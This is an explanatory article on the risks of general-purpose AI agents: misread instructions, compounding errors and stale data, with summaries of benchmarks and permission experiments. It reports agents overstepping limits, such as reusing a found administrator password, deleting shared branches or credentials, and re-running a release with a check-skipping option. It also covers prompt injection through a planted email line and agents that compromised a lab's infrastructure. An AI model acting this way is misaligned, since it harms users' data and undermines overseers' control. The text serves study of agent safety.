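# Why general-purpose AI agents are risky: misread intent, persistent errors and stale knowledge

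## What a general-purpose agent is and the three ways it fails

An AI agent is an AI model that works in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and then choosing the next action. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which produces text in response to text. An agent is general-purpose when its makers offer it for many kinds of tasks across many tools and a user can instruct it in ordinary language. For example, the same agent may repair a program and reschedule a meeting.

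Such an agent can do harm even when nobody attacks it and it has no hostile goal. It can misread what the user wanted, build on its own early mistake, or act on information that has changed since it checked.

The idea of a machine that pursues goals dates back to at least 1950, when the information theorist Claude Shannon built a metal mouse that found its way through a maze by trial and error, as Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024) recount in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*. Interest in agents based on language models grew rapidly in 2023 with open-source projects such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI, which added software that let a chatbot's model browse the web and run code. These agents mostly got stuck. At a workshop in May 2024, Toner and colleagues asked one agent to reserve a specific book at a specific library branch in Washington, and it reserved the wrong book at the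 wrong branch.

Agents in late 2026 do far longer jobs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, though they remain weaker at work that calls for judgment (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents at OpenAI completed, without human intervention, 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March, although the mix of tasks also changed. For longer tasks of four to eight hours, OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful ones.

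### The loop, step by step

Suppose an office manager gives an agent access to the firm's customer database, email and calendar, and types, "Clear out the old customer records before the audit."

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to turn that text into actions, such as deleting a file. This software is called the harness, or "scaffolding" in many papers. Toner and colleagues describe it as usually a simple program that writes prompts for the model and converts the model's output into a form that other systems accept.

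The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives when it chooses its next action. At the start, the context holds the manager's instruction, a list of the available tools and any standing rules from the firm. The model then produces a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies its inputs. Here it might be a calendar search for "audit". The harness runs the search and adds the result, an entry for Thursday at ten, to the context. Researchers call the returned text an observation.

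The model then receives the whole context again, with one more call and its result added, and generates a call to list the database's tables. In later steps, it queries the database for old customers, runs a deletion, and sends the manager a short email. The loop ends when the model produces a closing message instead of a tool call. The whole sequence is called a run or, in many papers, a trajectory.

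The model's only information about the database, or anything else in the outside world, is the tool results in its context, and each result is a snapshot from when the tool ran. If a clerk edits a customer's record a minute later, the text in the context stays the same until the agent queries the database again, and nothing in the basic loop forces it to. A wrong guess also stays in the context, next to the manager's instruction, and can influence every later choice.

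A context has a limited length and normally ends with the session. Many harnesses therefore add memory, which means they store information outside the context, for instance in a file of notes, and bring it back in later steps or sessions. An agent might note on Monday which table holds the customer records and start from that note on Friday. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, note that memory lets an agent carry out sequences of action that persist over time. Memory also keeps old snapshots in use for longer.

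*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of clinical AI, reserves the term "agent" for systems that plan towards a goal, keep a context or memory, select tools, evaluate intermediate results and adapt what they do next. Sending text through several steps in a fixed order does not by itself make a program an agent, even if the program calls a language model several times and uses outside tools.

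### What generality is, and what it is not

Generality is different from independence, skill or access, though it is easily confused with them. *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, *Nature*, August 2026) separates them by describing an agent along four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy is the ability to perceive an environment and have a causal effect on it. Goal complexity rises as a goal breaks down into more subgoals, with more trade-offs and constraints among them. Generality is the ability to operate effectively across different roles, contexts and tasks.

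Each dimension runs from 0 to 5. On generality, a system at level 1 masters one task, such as a single game; level 2 covers a family of closely related tasks; level 3 takes in domains that call for different cognitive abilities; and level 5 means every cognitive task that humans do. In their 2025 paper Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated four systems, all of them old by now:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
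|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These are the two researchers' judgments, not measurements, but the pattern is plausible. Waymo's car ranks above ChatGPT-3.5 on everything except generality, because it drives among real people without a driver but does nothing else. ChatGPT-3.5 could translate, give advice and write code, but it could not take actions online by itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the same generality and more efficacy, because it could operate a browser and call other programs. The same model can have a very different profile once someone connects new tools to it.

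The efficacy scale fits office agents less well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated environments, physical ones, and "mediated" ones, in which the system affects the world only through human intermediaries. An agent that deletes rows from a live database fits none of the three, because no human intervenes between the command and its effect, and the loss can be permanent even though the agent never touches a physical object. Toner and colleagues handle this case better. They note that purely digital actions can seriously affect people's welfare and rights, and that an agent needs no robot body to change the real world.

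Skill and permissions vary separately as well. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* observes that an agent that does well on benchmarks still has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* compares a capable agent with few permissions, or modest behaviour, to an employee who has full administrator access but by policy carries out only a narrow set of everyday tasks. Permissions determine an agent's reach, meaning the systems and data it can change, regardless of how general the agent is. A very general agent may be able to edit only one calendar, while a nightly script with no generality can purge an entire database.

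The Kasirzadeh and Gabriel definition counts only tasks on which an agent operates *effectively*. This is a problem when discussing failure, because an agent can do damage on any task people give it, including those it does badly. The library agent of 2024 was general-purpose in the sense that it accepted a free-form request and worked on it with a general tool, but it was also unreliable.

The refund form on a shop's website is a single-purpose program. The customer types an order number, and the program looks up the order in one table, checks that the purchase is less than thirty days old and returns the money to the card that paid. A programmer decided in advance what "refund" means, which table holds the orders and that the program should look them up at the moment of payment. The form may well contain bugs, but a bug tends to do the same wrong thing each time, and it affects only refunds.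 A general-purpose agent has to settle the meaning, the table and the timing during the run, from an instruction that its programmers never saw. This freedom makes the agent useful, but with broad access it also makes an ordinary error more harmful.

### One instruction, three failures

The manager in the example wants the agent to delete accounts that closed more than seven years ago, which the firm should no longer hold under its own rules. The instruction includes none of these details.

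"Old" could refer to accounts that closed long ago, customers who have stopped buying, or records left over from an earlier computer system. Suppose the agent decides it means customers who have bought nothing for two years. It finds the right table, writes a correct query and deletes the records it intended to, including several hundred open accounts with unpaid invoices that the auditors will ask to see. This is a misreading, because the agent acted on an interpretation of the instruction that the user did not intend. The mistake is partly due to underspecification, which means that the instruction leaves the goal, the relevant context or the limits on action open. A new clerk would face the same gap, but one who had been through last year's audit would probably have the context to fill it.

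Now suppose the agent understands the request correctly. At its second step, it lists the tables in the database, finds "customers" and "customers_old", and picks "customers_old" because of its name. But the billing software still relies on that table, and a botched data transfer years ago marked thousands of active customers in it as closed. The agent filters for accounts that closed more than seven years ago, gets a believable number of rows, deletes them and emails the manager that the job is done. Every later step follows sensibly from the choice of table. That choice is the first mistake, meaning the earliest step that was wrong given the evidence the agent had at that point. The agent had only the names to go by and didn't check which table was in use.

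The agent can also read the instruction correctly, find the right table and still delete the wrong record. On Tuesday it sends the manager a list of 412 accounts to delete. Overnight, a former customer places an order and the sales team reopens the account. The manager approves the list on Wednesday morning, and the agent deletes the reopened account with the rest. The list was correct when the agent read it on Tuesday, but it has become a stale observation, a tool result still in the context that no longer matches the source.

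These failures can overlap. A misreading can act like any other early mistake if the agent never revisits it, and a stale list saved in memory can mislead a run weeks later. Distinguishing them is still useful because they need different remedies. Asking the manager what "old" meant would have saved the open accounts in the first version of the story, but it would not have helped with the wrong table. Rereading the database just before the deletion would have saved the returning customer.

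### Attacks and goals of the agent's own

The same deletion could have other causes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a safety feature of the company's coding agent, gives four reasons why an agent may take a dangerous action. The first is overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the user's goal and tries to help but does more than the user would approve. For example, it might find an administrator's password in an email and use it to delete records that its own account has no permission to delete. The second is an honest mistake, in which the agent misjudges what its action will affect, for instance by taking a shared database for a test copy. The third is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a customer's email with a line ordering the deletion of a rival's account. The fourth is a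 misaligned model, which might pursue a goal of its own.

Anthropic added that it did not currently see misaligned models of this kind in practice, though it tests every release for them. It wrote this around the time of Claude Opus 4.6, so the remark may be out of date. In September, OpenAI disclosed that it had shut down a service it used for training on 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI gave no motive for the agents' actions in the disclosure, so it does not show that they had goals of their own. It is still a reason to be cautious about assuming that no such models exist.

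Planted text is easier to set apart, at least in principle, because the agent returns to the manager's task once the attacker's line is removed from the email. When an agent misreads "old" or works from Tuesday's list, there is no planted instruction to remove, and all the text in its context may be genuine and well meant.

The boundary between overeager behaviour and misreading is much less clear. Anthropic's examples of overeagerness include an agent that deleted shared branches, which are parallel versions of a program's code, "from a misinterpreted instruction". That agent may have misunderstood the request, or it may have understood the goal and exceeded its authority. An instruction can be as unclear about its limits as about its goal, and an agent that misjudges the limits will look overeager even when it has the goal right. Honest mistakes also include errors with different causes.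 An agent may treat a live table as disposable because it guessed wrongly at step two, or because the table was disposable when it last checked.

Anthropic can ignore the differences between these causes because its safety feature blocks a dangerous action whatever caused it. The manager who wants the right records deleted by Thursday needs to know the cause, because a blocked deletion leaves the job undone and the agent will try again from the same context.

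## How broad reach turns an ordinary error into serious harm

The argument that general-purpose agents are riskier starts with the number of actions a program can take. An office agent can take many more than the refund form, which allows very few.

A program with one job accepts a few kinds of input and can take a few kinds of action. A wrong order number can't make a refund form delete a customer's record or write to an auditor, because the programmer never gave the form those actions.

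Agents can have narrow interfaces too. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, point out that an agent that only summarises a message doesn't need tools that send, forward or delete email. They write mainly about attackers, but note that a single mistake by the agent can also trigger any tool on its list.

The makers of a general-purpose agent cannot trim the list this way, because they do not know what the next user will ask for. One user needs the mailbox and another needs the database, so the harness offers both. The form's programmer built in limits, often without noticing, but the agent has to infer them from the instruction and from general knowledge of how offices work. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform from a $100,000 investment. The instruction does not specify which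 platforms the agent may use, what conduct is off limits or when the agent should come back for consent.

Users can't realistically write down every limit. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the problem to contracts between people, which have gaps mostly because a complete contract would be impossible or too costly to write. The office manager would have to list everything that must not happen to the firm's data before Thursday.

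Each additional system makes it harder for an agent to infer what the user intends, because each has its own rules and few firms write them all down. Accounting software has rules about closed periods, for example, and a mailbox has rules about who may be told what. More systems also give an error more ways to spread. An agent can copy something from any system it has access to into any other, so n systems give n(n − 1) routes, or 6 for three systems and 90 for ten. A wrong balance in the customer database can end up in a spreadsheet and then in an email to the auditors. Hardly anyone sees the whole run, because the database administrator, who would recognise a strange deletion, does not read the manager's email, and the manager does not read query logs.

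Agents are gaining this kind of reach quickly. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) estimates the use of 177,436 public agent tools from their download counts. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of estimated use. General-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer, drove the increase. Download counts do not show what agents did with the tools, and most of the tools that change things support medium-stakes work such as editing files.

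### A calculation with unstated limits

If a task involves n unstated limits and the agent overlooks each one independently with probability q, it breaks at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 1%, that probability is 3% for n = 3 and 63% for n = 100. To reduce the risk with 100 limits to 3%, the agent would have to overlook each one only about 0.03% of the time, or about 33 times less often.

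The value of q is invented, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. An agent that mistakes "customers_old" for a disposable copy will break every limit that protects that table at once. In the extreme case, the agent overlooks either all 100 limits or none. The chance of any breach is then only 1%, but all 100 limits are broken when it happens. The average number of broken limits per task is one whether or not the oversights are independent. When oversights tend to occur together, the formula overstates how often something goes wrong and doesn't show how bad it is when it does.

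Different models also tend to make the same oversights. In *OverAct*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) recorded which unnecessary tools seven models called when handling private data. The overlap between pairs of models averaged 0.76, where 1 means identical choices. A second model checking the first may therefore miss some of the same limits.

The value of n is also hard to determine. It counts only the limits that a particular task comes near, which can be far fewer than the rules attached to all the agent's tools. For example, an agent that moves a meeting does not come near most of the payroll rules. The formula also counts every breach the same, whether the agent viewed a private calendar or deleted the ledger.

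### Goals that leave something out

The calculation treats a broken limit as an accident. An agent's goal can also push it towards breaking a limit, when what it was asked for competes with something nobody mentioned. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) use a mathematical model to study this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

A human cares about L attributes of the world but gives a robot a goal that mentions only J of them, where J is smaller than L. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, one per attribute, and the human's utility U rises with each of them. Each attribute has a minimum value. Resources are limited, so only states where a function C is zero or less are possible. Because C also rises with each attribute, increasing one attribute eventually means reducing another. The robot changes the world bit by bit to maximize its own score, the proxy utility.

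Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and U is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers cannot add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are hard, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the goal.

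Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and every floor is zero. Utility is then 16. If the system shifts resources evenly towards revenue and engagement, utility first rises to 20, when all four numbers stand at 5. The system keeps going because its own score, now 10, can still grow. It ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, which leaves utility at about 14.1, less than at the start.

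The first theorem generalises the ending by showing that, if the process settles in a final state, every attribute the goal does not mention has fallen to its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the goal does mention. The score would rise, so the state would not be final. Diversity is lost because it takes up resources that could raise the score, even though nothing in the goal opposes it.

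Hitting a floor may be harmless if the floor is high enough. The second theorem gives the conditions for serious harm. For every level of utility u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be compact, which roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This tends to be true when each further unit of an attribute adds less value or requires giving up more of the others. If the condition holds, then for any u, however bad, a low enough floor on an unmentioned attribute guarantees that the robot eventually drives utility down to u or below. This is true whichever attributes the human mentions and however the robot optimises. The guarantee does not hold in general without compactness.

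An office agent is not much like this robot, because it usually stops after a limited number of steps instead of optimising forever, and it usually gains nothing by deleting the wrong table. The model fits better when the task competes with things the user didn't mention. For example, if a manager asks an agent to free up disk space, it can do so by deleting any backups the manager forgot to mention.

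The theorem holds even with a single omitted attribute, so it does not prove that harm grows with the number of connected systems. The link to reach comes from one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies. They show that if the robot must leave every unmentioned attribute exactly as it was, a suitable proxy goal can no longer diverge from the human's utility. They acknowledge that this is difficult to enforce when nobody can list the attributes. A narrow interface partly enforces it even without a list, because an agent that can only use the refund form cannot alter the customer archive.

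The other remedy is for the human to revise the goal at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because between revisions the robot could ruin an attribute the goal omits for a negligible gain, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. If the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough, the human can ensure steady improvement by always naming the attributes that currently matter most. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls during the manager's lunch break may act too fast for these revisions to keep up.

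Researchers had already studied this problem as "side effects", the changes an agent makes while pursuing a goal that the goal does not cover. In 2017, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed penalising an agent for its impact, measured against how the world would have been if the agent had never existed. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes how Krakovna and colleagues later penalised agents for making states unreachable, and how Grinsztajn and colleagues had systems learn which actions are reversible from the order in which events occur.

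Kovalenko and Redchych apply the idea to tool calls. Every tool in their test environment has one of four declared effects: it calculates, reads, writes something that someone can correct later, or destroys. Sending an email counts as destroying, although it deletes nothing, because the sender cannot take it back once people have read it.

Such labels help decide when an agent should ask first, but they cannot show whether a change is wanted. Deleting the accounts that closed more than seven years ago is destructive, but the manager wants it done. Labels on single calls can also miss harm caused by several calls together. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, warns that individually harmless actions can cause trouble in combination, and that the number of possible combinations makes them hard to anticipate.

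### Stakes, reversibility and affordances

The damage an error does also depends on what the agent is working on. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published by the nonprofit Partnership on AI in September 2025, uses three factors to decide how closely automated systems should monitor an agent.

Stakes are how serious a failure's consequences could be. They are high if the agent handles sensitive personal or financial data or can alter critical code, and low if it schedules meetings or summarises text. Reversibility is how easily someone can correct a failure after the agent acts. Payments, deletions and sent messages count as irreversible, while work in a test environment is reversible. Affordances are what the agent's architecture lets it do. An agent with few constraints chooses and chains its own tools, makes long plans and keeps memory across sessions, while a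 constrained one follows a predefined workflow.

Generality is mainly a matter of affordances. A nightly script that purges a database has very few affordances but still rates badly on stakes and reversibility. General-purpose agents are also difficult to rate in advance, because stakes and reversibility change with each new task. The framework lists scheduling as a low-stakes example, but moving a board meeting sends a message to every director, and the framework treats sent messages as irreversible.

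### Experiments on tools and permissions

If breadth itself causes harm, a model should behave worse with many varied tools than with few. Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing this. They gave models the same requests, such as "check my balance", while increasing the number of available tools from 4 to 48, and compared the number of tools each model called with the smallest number needed. The ratio of tools called to tools needed rose to 1.97 with 24 tools available, then levelled off, reaching 2.00 with 36.

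Each subject area had only six tools of its own, so the larger sets included tools from other areas. A banking assistant, for example, might also have had smart-home tools. In a second experiment, the researchers added tools from the same area instead. The ratio rose from 3.60 with ten tools to 4.21 with fifteen, then levelled off. These figures are higher than those in the main experiment partly because the second experiment left out the most precise requests. Still, half of all the unnecessary calls in the main experiment fetched more information closely related to the request. A few tools closely related to the request therefore seem to matter more than a long list of unrelated ones.

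Zhang and colleagues explain this with a simple model. If missing a necessary tool is r times as bad as calling an unnecessary one, the best policy is to call any tool whose chance of being necessary exceeds 1/(1 + r). With r = 9, the threshold is 10%. Each added tool might exceed it, but unrelated tools rarely do. The researchers offer this as an interpretation, not a finding about what happens inside the models. They tested only the retrieval of private data. Human reviewers judged 71% of a sample of the extra calls unwanted, but none of those calls deleted or changed anything.

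*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compared the same models with and without tools. In a simulated bank, two older open models received transfer requests along with a rule that no transfer could exceed $1,000. Llama 3.1 never gave advice that broke the rule when it had no tools, but with tools it attempted or made forbidden transfers in 63% of the baseline cases and 85% of the ambiguous ones. Part of this difference comes from the study's design, since a model without tools cannot transfer money. The result also fits poorly with the argument that agents are risky because they are general, since this agent had only two tools, one for transfers and one for writing a log.

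Narrower permissions help considerably. *Lingering Authority* (2026) compared several levels of access for coding agents across 17 scenarios. With full access, the agent broke a limit in every run. A fixed list of allowed tools reduced this only to 82%, and a coarse sandbox, which closes off part of the computer, to 86%. Neither could let the agent read one file and forbid it to read the next. A system that granted access to particular resources for one phase of the task and then withdrew it had no violations in 85 runs. This result is less surprising because the system enforces the limits itself. In a separate, more informative test, agents completed all 20 runs under this system, as many as under the looser controls.

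*PRISM* (2026), which removes tools that an agent's role does not need, likewise reduced the reach of errors without a significant drop in completed tasks. Its results were weakest on the benchmark with the most tools, but that benchmark also had the highest share of risky tools, so the number of tools may not be the reason.

Agents often choose more powerful tools than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found this across many models, both in their first choice of tool and after a weaker tool had temporarily failed. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, told agents how much privilege each tool carries. This cut the unnecessary use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half. On most models, though, the label mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool until the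 standard ones had failed.

The harness can matter as much as the tools. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often four coding agents took out-of-scope actions across about 7,500 runs of harmless tasks. When casually asked to tidy a folder, several agents deleted the only copy of a set of production credentials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in a harness that asks before continuing and in 27.7% in one with permissive defaults. The harnesses differ in other ways too, but the model's generality can't explain the gap because the model was the same in both.

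None of these experiments isolates the effect of generality. Researchers would have to keep the model, permissions, approval rules and test task the same and change only the range of work the agent is meant for. The evidence supports the more modest claim that wide permissions and missing checks turn errors into harm, and that generality matters largely because it gives people a reason to grant wide permissions.

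### Narrow services or general agents

Narrow automation can also do a great deal of damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of recommendation systems, which only rank content but which they link to misinformation, addiction and polarisation.

A general model can also notice things that a narrow program cannot. A purge script will delete old records on schedule even if the firm's lawyer has just emailed everyone to keep them for a court case. An agent with access to the mailbox could read the email and stop. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that, in one organisation's year of internal deployments, broad permissions let small mistakes have large consequences, while overly narrow ones left agents with incomplete information. Giving an agent broad read access but narrow write access is a reasonable compromise, although the broad read access exposes more private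 data.

Drexler (2019) makes the most developed case for narrow systems in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He proposes getting general capability from many AI services, including services that develop new services, and argues that a single general agent would add no compelling value. Sotala (2020) defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Translation is the standard example. A very good translation system needs to know about history, science and engineering, but it delivers only a translation. Similarly, an office system could know everything about audits but be allowed only to list accounts for the manager to delete.

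Separating knowledge from permission is the strongest part of Drexler's proposal, and it is consistent with the experiments above. A wider range of actions also does not reliably help, since *ToolCUA* (2026) found that giving strong models tools as well as control of the screen did not consistently improve their performance.

However, many users, like the one with $100,000, want to hand over the whole job. If the work is split among services, someone has to coordinate them, and if an AI system does that, an error can again pass from one service to the next. Drexler acknowledges that the services model has ample risks of its own.

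Organisations face a similar trade-off. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), conventional risk assessment requires a full list of what a system will do before deployment. Nobody can write that list for an agent with a broad remit, so many agents never get past the experimental stage. The usual solution is to restrict the agent's tasks until they can be listed, which limits it to narrower, more procedural work.

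Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, object to autonomy instead. They reviewed products and earlier research and concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control. They would rule out systems that write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints but would allow semi-autonomous ones, which people still partly control. They list versatility, the range of things an agent can do, as a separate property, so their argument would apply equally to a fully autonomous agent with a single purpose. The gap that Qu and colleagues found between harnesses is consistent with this view.

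Their scale is a poor guide to reach, however. Its top level covers any model that creates and runs new code, including an ordinary coding agent in a sealed test environment. An agent that can only call a fixed deletion tool ranks lower, even though it could empty a live database.

Madhulika Srikumar, who leads AI safety work at the Partnership on AI, argues in Tech Policy Press against relying on restrictions alone, because they assume that someone can predict the failures. She sees monitoring as the way to handle failures that nobody predicted. According to the Partnership on AI report, monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm people with alerts or miss critical failures. To prevent an irreversible loss, a monitor also has to stop a payment or deletion before it goes through.

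## How agents misread what the user wants

An agent's reach determines how much harm a misreading can do, but the misreading happens because no instruction contains everything the user wants. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) illustrates this with an exchange from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores. One person asks if there is any water in the refrigerator, and another says yes. When the first person can't see any and asks where it is, the other replies that it is "in the cells of the eggplant".

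That answer is true but doesn't help someone who is thirsty. Rewording the question doesn't help much either. Asking for drinkable water would rule out the eggplant but not a colleague's bottle, and excluding colleagues' bottles would still leave room for other unhelpful answers. People usually understand the question because they know why someone would ask about water. Linguists call this pragmatics, the part of meaning that comes from the situation, earlier conversations and shared culture. Schneier and Raghavan note that a competent person also knows when to ask, and that misunderstandings become more likely the more two people differ in age, culture and background.

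The office manager who typed "Clear out the old customer records before the audit" was also relying on context to convey what they meant, but the agent wasn't there for last year's audit, and perhaps nobody wrote down what the auditors wanted to see.

### Literal readings, wrong targets and unauthorised steps

An agent reads too literally when it follows the words of a request but misses their obvious purpose. Schneier and Raghavan imagine a user who wants to stop getting spam calls and an agent that has the phone company change the user's number. Similarly, the office agent could clear the old records from the customer table by moving them to a table named "archive", so the firm would still hold data it should have deleted.

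An agent can also understand what operation the user wants but apply it to the wrong target. In a case that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user typed "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared cluster of computers. The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, even though that job could have belonged to someone else.

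An agent can also err by doing more than the user authorised, even when it has the right goal and target. Another agent in the log tried to release some software, and when the command failed a safety check, the agent ran it again with an option that skips the check.

These errors can produce the same action. One user in the log asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern that matched some of their names and issued a command to delete those branches. It chose the wrong target if the user meant only the branches on their own machine, and it exceeded its authority if the user meant the shared ones but expected to see a list first.

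Anthropic's safety feature treats anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to clean up branches therefore does not authorise a mass deletion, whichever branches the user had in mind.

### Guessing the target

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents choose the wrong target or do too much. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 tasks from DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running. Typical tasks are deleting stale branches and undoing a faulty release. The researchers based each task on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the behaviour of a real tool.

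Each task's environment and correct action stayed the same, and only the instruction changed. The instructions varied across four levels of clarity about the action, four levels of precision about the object, and two settings for how far a mistake would spread. This gave 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in total. The most precise versions name a single object, while the vaguest use a phrase like "the old one" when several objects fit.

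A program then compared the environment before and after each run. It recorded a wrong target if the agent acted on any object other than the intended one. It recorded an over-scope action if the agent did more than the smallest operation the task needed, even on the right object. A run counted as a safe success only if the agent did the intended thing and made neither error.

The researchers tested three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4) in five model-harness combinations, with all approval requests turned off. None of the three is among the strongest models of late 2026. In runs where the agent acted, it made at least one of the two errors 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, depending on the combination. Across all runs, including those in which the agent asked a question or stopped, the rate was 27.0% to 46.3%. The lower range better indicates how often such a prompt leads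 to a bad action, although the prompts were often deliberately vague.

The runs in which agents acted show which gaps matter most:

| What Ji and colleagues varied | Safe success | Wrong target | Over-scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object, from named to vaguest | 67.9% to 8.6% | 9.6% to 75.1% | 31.4% to 87.0% |
| Action, from clear to vaguest | 50.9% to 29.4% | 31.9% to 50.4% | 47.3% to 66.3% |
| Setting, from contained to shared | 42.4% to 43.0% | 37.3% to 37.6% | 54.9% to 54.3% |

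Agents can often work out a vaguely described action if the object is clear. A user who names one expired file and mentions tidying up could want only a few things. A missing object is much harder to work out. In the logs, agents picked something plausible from their surroundings and went ahead. Guessing blindly among four equally likely candidates would produce a wrong-target rate of 75%.

The last row is the most worrying. A careful engineer slows down when a command affects a live system that other people depend on, but the agents acted about as often when the instruction placed the task on a shared system (64.0% of runs) as when it placed the task on a contained one (65.5%). The comparison has only two levels, but the pattern held for all five combinations.

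Over-scope rates also depended on what the agent was changing. They were 59.8% and 77.2% on the two groups of tasks that deal with running services, and between 14.4% and 37.6% on the other seven. Running services share settings, such as those for traffic and alerts, so an edit meant for one service can change how all of them behave. The instructions were equally vague in every group, so this is again an effect of reach.

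Some of the over-scope figures may reflect strict grading. Each task has one approved action, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may sometimes choose a defensible alternative or that the smallest necessary operation may be debatable. Even when the instruction named the object exactly, agents that acted went over scope 31.4% of the time. The large rise from that rate as the object becomes vaguer is more reliable than the rate itself.

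Counting only finished tasks would hide much of this overstepping. DeepSeek-v4 acted in 83% of its runs, far more than the other models, and had the highest rates of both safe success (36.8%) and overstepping (46.3%).

### Missing goals, context and limits

An instruction can be unclear about the goal, the context or the constraints, and Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared what happens in each case in *AM-BENCH*. The goal is the result the user wants. The context is the inputs and other details needed to produce that result, such as which source to trust. The constraints are the limits on what the agent may do and see.

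Researchers adapted 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks, including scheduling a meeting, transcribing audio and repairing broken software. Each task has one full version and six in which the goal, context or constraints are either ambiguous or missing. For example, one full task asks the agent to count the lines in a file and submit a single number. The version with an ambiguous goal asks the agent to "pick a suitable summary" of the file. The version with a missing goal includes the file's name and some restrictions but no instruction on what to do.

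The researchers ran five models (two from DeepSeek, two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, and GLM-5.3) in each of four harnesses, three times per version, for a total of 48 × 7 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if it was both complete and compliant. It was complete if the agent produced the required result through the required steps, and compliant if the agent kept to all the limits in the full version, including any that the researchers had removed from the instruction.

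| Version | Complete | Compliant | Successful | Tokens per run (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106.9 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 126.7 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 119.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181.1 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166.0 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 125.9 |
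| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138.1 |

When the request left out the goal, agents rarely finished the task but almost always stayed within the limits. The fall in completion to 12.5% overstates how badly they did, because nobody could reliably guess that a request that only names a file is asking for a line count. Agents that asked what the user wanted also got no reply, so those runs usually counted as incomplete.

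Unclear context mainly made agents do more work. They used 55% to 69% more tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, than they did with full information. Huang and colleagues suggest that much of the increase came from finding and comparing possible sources.

Missing constraints are the most dangerous gap for a user, because the work looks finished. Agents completed 77.5% of these runs, slightly more than with full information, but broke a limit in every completed run. A manager who received the meeting schedule would see three suitable time slots and a draft invitation, and would have no reason to suspect that the agent had opened a file of protected credentials.

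How well a model did with clear instructions was a poor guide to how well it did with unclear ones. Of the five models, the two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates with full information but the lowest average rates across the weaker versions. Results also varied between attempts. In the Codex harness, agents succeeded at least once in three attempts on 36.1% of the underspecified tasks, but succeeded all three times on only 9.7%. Someone who tries an agent once on a vague request may therefore see it succeed by luck and trust the agent with the next one.

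### Grading agents on limits nobody told them

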